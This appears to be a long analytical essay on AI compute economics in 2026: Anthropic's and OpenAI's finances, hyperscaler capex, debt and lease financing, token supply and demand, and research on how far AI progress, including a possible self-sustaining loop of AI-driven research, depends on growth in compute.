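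Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending has been growing. OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August, but its growth later stalled for two months.

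Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company mainly blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than compute under its long contracts, and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made a profit.

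Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion to replace the expensive short-term compute. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, a further $378 billion by the end of 2030 (an average of $116 billion a year), and the rest by 2045. If Anthropic kept spending just under 60% of its revenue on compute, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to cover that average, three times the current rate. If revenue grew 47% a quarter, it would reach that level in about nine months.

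These contracts would not be enough to keep compute spending growing fourfold a year. On that trend, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, so it would have to find another $30 billion of compute in a tight market.

### Hyperscaler spending

Hyperscalers own much of this compute, and they pay for data centers years before rent covers the cost. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives their capex to date and analysts' forecasts through 2030. The last column of the table shows how fast purchases of compute would grow if AI's share of the spending stayed the same and each dollar bought 40% more compute every year.

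| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Growth of compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 2.4-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.6-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.0-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.5-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.3-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.5-fold |

Analysts therefore expect spending to level off after 2027, well before AI takes up an implausible share of the economy. But their past forecasts have been far too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that their average forecast of 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) thinks Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will together spend $1 trillion in 2027, not counting Oracle.

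In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capex of the five largest hyperscalers with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Since early 2023, capex had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year and generated $542.9 billion. This was the first shortfall in data going back to 2011. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. The table gives each company's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex. The figures for Amazon and Meta come from Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), and those for Oracle cover June to August.

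| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch AI's trend had it turning negative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Around June 2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Oracle | −$5.4 billion | Already negative |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

Cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative earlier than the trend implied. Some of the shortfall is temporary, since Alphabet had to pay a $5.2 billion European Union fine and Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. Microsoft spent less than planned because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

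A shortfall of $14 billion over nine months is small for companies this size, but it could soon grow much larger. If operating cash flow grows 23% in 2027, the five companies will generate about $890 billion, roughly $210 billion less than analysts expect them to spend. Yicai reports that the rating agency S&P expects the largest hyperscalers to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

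### Debt and leases

Hyperscalers have several ways to fill the gap. Ehsan reports that the five companies cut share buybacks by $68 billion, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, in the first nine months of the year. Alphabet raised about $12 billion from selling shares and $29 billion from debt, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. Oracle has less room to borrow. According to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), it owes $125 billion and has a lower credit rating than its competitors. It has therefore started signing contracts in which customers pay in advance or bring their own chips.

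Leases let a company use a data center without paying the full construction cost. Meta will pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Capex figures leave out most such commitments. Fitzgerald reports that Google has future purchase commitments of $924 billion, along with $152 billion of leases that haven't started and other obligations.

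AI developers borrow in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic:

1. A company created for the purpose borrows the money in about 16 stages, as the chips arrive.
2. It buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
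4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips or leasing them to someone else.

Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no such promise and pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Lenders put up another $15.2 billion for five data centers to house chips for Anthropic, with Google covering part of the risk.

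When Anthropic announced the plan behind these loans in November 2025, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW with such loans through 2028, which would require up to $700 billion of debt at the first deal's price. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

However, most lenders were relying on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's, so the $4.5 billion raised without Broadcom's promise is better evidence of what investors think of Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Anthropic's suppliers also provide some of its capital. Amazon, for example, invested $8 billion in the company between 2023 and 2025 and sells it computing power. These arrangements make borrowing cheaper, but if Anthropic's revenue fell, its suppliers would lose sales and have to cover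 its debts at the same time.

Shareholders have become warier since Epoch AI's analysis. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29 after it reported its results, and Meta's fell 7% after it reported its own. Other bad news at both companies may have contributed, but Phillips (2026) argues in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it. Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities, so it could keep spending for a while even if investors hesitated.

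### How many tokens the chips can produce

Developers and cloud companies can repay this debt only if customers buy enough of the chips' output, which is mostly tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how many tokens the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce. These Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters, and that a typical request had a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000.

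The chips work in racks of 72, and each rack handles a batch of many requests at once. For every request, the chips do arithmetic and fetch data from memory. They can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a batch takes.

When a model reads a prompt, it can process all 8,000 tokens together. The rack loads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per request. A batch of 100 requests therefore needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic, so reading speed depends on computing power.

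A model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The rack reloads the parameters for every token, which takes 868 milliseconds over a 1,000-token answer. Loading the KV cache, the model's stored record of each conversation, adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request. The arithmetic takes only about 0.5 milliseconds per request, so writing speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data.

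Larger batches help because the rack can load the parameters once and use them to write a token for every request. Operators also let the chips read the next batch's prompts while they wait for memory. The time for a batch of B requests is then the larger of these two:

arithmetic = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

| Requests in the batch | Time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
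|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 300 | 1.02 seconds | 294,000 | 980 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 seconds | 667,000 | 380 |

Increasing the batch from 100 requests to 869 raises the rack's output sixfold and slows each user down by only about 30%. Beyond 869, arithmetic becomes the limit, and larger batches only make users wait longer. Operators can also have a small model predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks all at once. When memory is the limit, this roughly triples the speed at which a given batch generates text, but it doesn't speed up processing prompts.

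Real chips don't reach these speeds. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 measured runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. This lowered its estimate for a GB200 rack to 400,000 tokens per second. The 27,000 GB200 racks could therefore write about 11 billion tokens per second, and the 21,000 faster GB300 racks about as many again. Longer prompts reduce the total sharply:

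| Prompt length | World output on Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second |

A prompt 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40, because the model must relate each token to more earlier text and load a larger KV cache. The drop matters most for AI agents, which often work with long documents or large amounts of code.

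### Supply and demand for tokens

Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. It found signs that demand was growing about tenfold a year, both in the number of tokens Google processes and in an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of the tokens processed by all providers. If both rates continued, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year.

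Supply still looked ample at the time. Exponential View's total equals about 5 billion tokens per second. If that includes prompts, as Google's figure very likely does, and there were eight prompt tokens for each token generated, providers were generating only about 560 million tokens per second. The Blackwell chips alone could generate 36 times as many. This overstates the spare capacity, because developers also use chips for research and Kimi K2.6 is probably much smaller than the leading closed models.

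The case for a coming shortage depends more on how much heavy users might want. Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens per day, and some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy 25 million from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily worked at those rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. With the longest prompts, the Blackwell chips could generate 500 million per second.

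The estimates of demand have several weaknesses:

- Apple's $300 is a spending limit, so actual use may be much lower.
- Token counts combine small models with large ones. Ten times as many tokens need less than ten times the compute if most of the new ones come from small models.
- Prices changed over the period, so some of the growth came from cheaper tokens and might not have happened at a fixed price.
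- The Google and Exponential View figures count tokens that providers actually served, so they leave out requests that customers would have made if capacity or prices had allowed.

Token use also can't keep growing tenfold a year on hardware that grows 3.4-fold unless models become about three times as efficient each year. The compute needed for a fixed score on a science test has been falling 3.2-fold a year, which is about the rate required. Much of the growth in token use may therefore come from AI getting cheaper, in which case it isn't evidence of a coming shortage.

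Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw compute. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations put particular strain on memory capacity, which faster arithmetic does little to relieve. Epoch AI estimates that demand is growing faster than the capacity to run agents, so the ratio of demand to that capacity rises 2.2-fold a year, compared with almost threefold when supply is measured by raw compute.

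Epoch AI also estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. The world has about 30 million software engineers, so that is between one and six leading-model agents for each. Engineers who run dozens of agents in parallel could use up that capacity without demand from anyone else.

### Higher prices and less compute for research

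A shortage should raise the price of compute, which gives owners more money to build with and makes lenders more willing to finance them. This is already happening to some extent. Wallstreetcn's *甲骨文电话会* (2026) reports that Oracle renewed or resold all the chip contracts that expired between June and August for 20% more. Most of the chips were at least four years old, and customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's capacity. If chips keep their value this long, a data center has more time to pay for itself.

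Developers have been slower to charge more. In March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users reached their usage limit for a five-hour period in 20 minutes. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product. Competition also holds prices down. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

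Developers are therefore paying more for extra compute while charging less for what they make with it. Most of the gain from scarcity goes to cloud companies and chip makers, which can use it to build more capacity, while developers have less left to spend on compute. Anthropic's operating margin, adjusted for stock-based pay and donations, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, mainly because of the cost of short-term compute.

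Customers also compete with researchers for chips. Heim cited reports that about 60% of compute at leading developers went to research. Suppose a developer uses the other 40% to serve customers, and in a year its total compute quadruples while its customers use ten times as many tokens. Without better efficiency, serving customers would then take all of its compute. If serving each token took 3.2 times less compute, customers would need only 31%, which would leave 69% for research.

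When customers will pay for every available chip, each experiment uses chips that could have earned revenue. But cutting research would delay the better models that bring in future revenue. Developers can instead drop less valuable products first, as OpenAI did when it closed its video generator Sora while its coding assistant was growing fast.

Researchers are also using far more inference compute. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, usage would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't continue for long. Meanwhile, this usage adds to the demand for chips without bringing in any revenue.

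### The risk that demand disappoints

Coding agents may have caused a single burst of growth. You and Bye compare their success since late 2025 with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold. Williams (2026) warns in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that demand for Anthropic's products may be close to saturation, which would make it hard for the company to pay for the compute it has promised to buy.

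The equipment could also lose its value too soon. *AI Capex Arms Race* compares the buildout to a company bought with borrowed money and asks what happens if inference becomes 100 times cheaper before the equipment has paid for itself. Each chip would then produce far more tokens, but its owner would earn less from it unless customers bought many more tokens.

The buildout needs roughly $430 billion of revenue a year to cover depreciation and a 6% return for investors. Hyperscalers' capex from 2025 to 2027 comes to about $2.3 trillion. Google says about 65% of its spending goes on servers and networks that last six years, and the rest on data centers that last seven to 40. If every hyperscaler has the same split and data centers last 20 years, these assets lose about $290 billion of value a year. A 6% return on the $2.3 trillion adds about $140 billion.

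If AI companies pay just under 60% of their revenue to the owners of compute, as Anthropic does, they need about $700 billion a year in revenue to fund the buildout. The whole generative AI industry's revenue was nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026, according to an estimate by You and Bye. It would have to almost double every year to reach $700 billion by mid-2028. Some of the capex serves ordinary cloud customers and advertising, which lowers the revenue needed, but electricity and staff costs raise it. The industry could therefore pay for the buildout even if it grew much more slowly than it has, but not if it went a year without growth.

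The main reply to the skeptics is that customers have already signed contracts, but these are weaker evidence than they look because so many come from the same few developers. 中财网's *北美云厂商Capex激增拖累现金流 但AI订单2.5万亿锁定长期增长* (2026) puts the undelivered orders of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle at $2.5 trillion, up $160 billion in a quarter. Anthropic's commitments alone equal more than a third of that total, although some are with other suppliers. If Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't pay, a large part of the orders would disappear.

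Actual sales are better evidence. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39% from a year earlier at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google's. You and Bye also expect AI revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, because many people and companies have yet to adopt existing ones. Oracle's higher prices for old chips are evidence, at least so far, against equipment losing value quickly.

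### Shortage or weak demand

Revenue growth can slow because customers want less or because developers lack the compute to serve them. Anthropic's third quarter fits both explanations. It paid extra for compute at short notice, which suggests it had more demand than it could serve, but it also cut prices, which suggests that competitors were attracting its customers.

Rental prices and utilization can help show whether slower revenue growth comes from limited supply or weak demand. If revenue slows while old chips still rent for more than before and sit idle only 2% of the time, the limit is supply. If rents and utilization also fall, demand is too weak to justify the buildout. Oracle's next few quarters will show whether its 20% increases continue as more data centers open.

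Anthropic's revenue has to grow at least 41% a quarter to keep up with compute spending that grows fourfold a year, and OpenAI's has to grow at least 32% a quarter to keep up with threefold growth. One weak quarter would matter little for Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Two or three weak quarters in a row would make it much harder to sign the new contracts that fourfold growth requires.

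Hyperscalers will probably announce their 2027 capex plans with their results around the end of January. Plans well above $1.1 trillion would mean they still expect demand to justify the spending. The interest rate on debt that no supplier has guaranteed would show whether lenders agree. If developers can borrow much more than $4.5 billion without a guarantee at 8.5% or less, they can keep expanding even after their suppliers can guarantee no more debt.

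## How far AI progress depends on more compute

A shortage of power, chips or money would slow the growth of compute, but AI progress might slow by less. Developers improve their models partly by training them with more compute and partly by finding better algorithms and data. The shortage would directly reduce only the gains from more compute. The gains from better algorithms and data might also shrink, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

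Suppose training compute starts to double every year instead of quadrupling, which halves its growth rate. If better algorithms come only from more experiments, the pace of AI progress would also halve. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, progress would slow by about a quarter. If developers could use AI systems as researchers to find better algorithms faster, progress might hardly slow.

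### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill and colleagues argue that progress would halve. They measure it by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, and reason in three steps:

1. Time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute times the efficiency of the algorithms. Ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.
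2. Algorithms improve because developers run experiments, and improvements get harder to find. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, developers have to keep increasing experimental compute.
3. Developers increase training compute and experimental compute at about the same rate.

Together these give:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The elasticity of time horizon to effective compute, γ (gamma), is about 0.45. In the brackets, the 1 is the direct effect of training compute, and λ/β is the effect of experiments on algorithms. λ/β is the ratio from Jones's equation, with experimental compute in place of research effort, and is about 0.95 in one estimate for OpenAI. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizon.

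Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. The table applies their γ to a developer whose training compute had been growing fourfold a year.

| Case | Growth of training compute | Improvement of algorithms | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 7 months |
| Only compute slows | 2-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 9 months |
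| Compute and algorithms both slow | 2-fold a year | 1.9-fold a year | 14 months |

The first row matches the trend that METR measured from 2019 to 2025. The match doesn't test the model, because Whitfill and colleagues derived the 3.5-fold figure from that trend.

The second step is the most doubtful, because it assumes that progress is limited by experiments and not by a lack of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software explosion from the start. In an appendix, they add research staff and assume it grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of how fast compute grows. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

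That small difference depends on slow hiring. If AI systems that do research made the supply of research labor grow tenfold a year, the same formula would give a reduction of only about 28%. But these systems run on chips, so a chip shortage would also limit how many a developer could use.

### The test and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the step is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

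The 30 data points came from several benchmarks, and most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the ratio of data to model size varied within the family. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%.

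The test supports the claim that more training compute lengthens models' time horizons. It can't show whether better algorithms need more experiments, because it was designed to compare models with the same algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections as of 2025, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. AI would then reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its earlier rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

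The delays would be even longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the weaker results for the largest models might suggest. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

However, time horizons have since grown faster than the forecast assumed. According to METR, they have doubled every 131 days since 2023, about 1.6 times as fast as the seven-month trend, while training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. The ratio between the two growth rates is therefore less constant than the model requires. Faster progress also makes a late slowdown in compute growth less important, because AI could reach month-long tasks before it starts.

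### Replacing experiments with researchers

A good researcher can save compute by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labor can replace compute in this way, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table shows how much research output would rise if a developer had more research labor but no more compute, assuming labor and compute start out equally important.

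| Elasticity of substitution | 2 times the labor | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 330-fold |

If the elasticity is below one, adding AI researchers can raise research output only up to a limit. A software explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion is possible if diminishing returns are weak enough.

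Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If developers respond to such a price change by using much more compute per employee, compute and employees are easy to substitute for each other. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58.

They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The number they can run depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. If a developer has ten times as much research compute but its models also take ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Each experiment became more expensive over the decade, even though each operation became cheaper. Developers kept shifting their spending towards compute anyway,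 which suggests they couldn't replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the margin of error includes zero.

The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments per developer constant. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

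There is some evidence against the first version. If only the raw amount of compute mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. The second version would be weaker if AI became much better than people at predicting large results from small experiments, because researchers who could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size could test a thousand times as many ideas with the same compute.

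Even with a near-zero elasticity, AI progress could slow less than compute growth does. If research compute and training compute both grow half as fast, the ratio between them stays the same, so the developer can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Algorithms could then keep improving at the old pace, and time horizons would double about every nine months.

### Algorithms that work better at scale

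Slower chip growth could also reduce the value of improvements that researchers have already found. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models and saw little benefit, but it became very useful once models were large enough for memory to be a serious problem.

Scale-dependent algorithms like this account for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the result as progress of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Tadepalli took a more extreme figure from the same study, 9% a year for gains that didn't depend on scale. Either way, part of what looks like better software comes from applying old ideas to larger training runs, and that part would shrink if those runs stopped growing.

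Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small. He illustrates it with invented figures for a developer that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026:

- To match the 2026 model, the 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP. The new algorithms therefore look about 3.3 times as efficient.
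- If the developer trained a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10²⁵ FLOP, the old algorithms would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match it. On a fixed amount of compute, the gain is only 2.5-fold.

In this example, the usual method overstates the growth rate of efficiency by about 30%. The error would be much larger if compute had grown a thousandfold between an algorithm's discovery and the measurement of its benefit. Davidson thinks developers probably compare their algorithms every few months, which leaves little time for compute to grow. But historical studies often compare models many years apart, so his argument applies less to estimates based on them.

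Researchers may also have found scale-dependent algorithms because they were looking for them. A developer that expects ten times as much compute in two years has good reason to prefer ideas that work on larger models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, it would look for ideas that help at the current size. The historical record can't show how many it would find, because developers have had little reason to search for them.

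The AI company Magic, which has fewer than 100,000 chips, is a partial test of whether large efficiency gains require that many. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the training compute. Magic then trained a larger model for about $4 million that predicted text better than any openly available base model it tested. A company with few chips can therefore make large efficiency gains. However, predicting text is only one measure of ability, and DeepSeek may have spent more on training to make its model cheaper to run.

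Better data can also improve models without more chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At that size, newer data cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score 12-fold, and newer designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year at a fixed and very small amount of compute.

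That is well above 9% a year, but it doesn't show that data can keep improving without more compute. Developers increasingly use AI models to filter text and write training examples, which takes chips. Epoch AI also warns that estimates of software progress are very uncertain, and that changing some of their assumptions could alter the results almost tenfold.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November, is the best public record of how fast OpenAI's base models have improved. A base model has finished pretraining but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant. The paper gives the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

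Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the whole text. A lower loss means better predictions. For example, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 80% gives 0.22. OpenAI used its own computer code as the test text.

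In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the probability that the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterward.

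Steady growth in compute shouldn't produce an acceleration like this. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so progress should gradually slow. Either OpenAI suddenly used much more compute for pretraining, or its algorithms and data improved much faster than before.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it applied two years of research all at once to a new model and then used chips it had been unable to use well before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this explanation. If the gains of 2026 belong partly to the two years before, loss fell by about 0.06 a year over the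 whole period. That is still nearly three times the earlier rate, but much less than seven.

Measurement problems could account for some of the change. Mowshowitz says that the test text was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But that switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why loss began to fall faster in 2026.

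The evidence doesn't yet refute Whitfill and colleagues' model. If OpenAI used far more compute to pretrain its 2026 models, the faster progress matches their model's prediction. If it didn't, algorithmic progress sped up without a matching increase in training compute, and compute is less of a limit than they assumed. Raschka points out that OpenAI hasn't plotted loss against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from algorithms.

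### Gains after pretraining

Loss also leaves out the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and stressed that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

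If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gain is very large. The index rises by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, so a developer would expect to need about 30 times as much compute to gain 22 points.

Faster progress in pretraining may also take time to affect what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss but no matching break in two capability indexes. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use long outputs.

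Reinforcement learning and long outputs also need chips. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which spend more compute on each answer. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Some of the recent progress may therefore have come from new ways to use compute.

The effect of a chip shortage is harder to predict because a developer with too few chips for a larger pretraining run could use them for reinforcement learning instead, where the first increases in compute seem to have brought large gains. But once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the developer's compute, increasing it further would again require more chips.

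### Research compute at Anthropic

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, which could be read as evidence that AI labor can replace chips. Lorica adds that the 80% applies to the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Anthropic could also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had a strong incentive to do so. If AI helps researchers produce twice as many ideas, the company needs about twice as much compute to test them. He uses this formula:

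software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labor alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast. Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 times as much labor to double the pace of progress without more compute. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%.

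If he is right, AI researchers make experimental compute more valuable, and a shortage of that compute would reduce the benefit they bring. His result depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, and the company has published no figures that would confirm it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the acceleration in AI progress. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much with research. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, so Anthropic may have made the same change as OpenAI a year later. In that case, much of the acceleration would come from a new training method rather than from AI doing research.

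### The threshold for self-sustaining progress

The strongest reason to think AI progress could become independent of chip growth is that better AI can find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI would have to help research for this loop to sustain itself. Their threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

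1. A one-point gain on the index makes AI research 15% more productive.
2. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient.
3. The extra efficiency raises the index by about another point, and the cycle repeats.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that each point has added around 9% to that productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a one-point gain leads to about 0.6 points more, then another 0.35, and so on. These further gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 1.4 points.

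At 9%, the loop speeds up progress, but progress still depends on growth in compute and research staff. In the long run, halving the growth of both would halve the growth of capabilities. AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people only above the threshold.

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The table shows the threshold recalculated for other estimates of this rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming that research effort still grows threefold a year.

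| Improvement of algorithms | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Pretraining of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold a year | Pretraining of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold a year | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | All stages of training | 7% |

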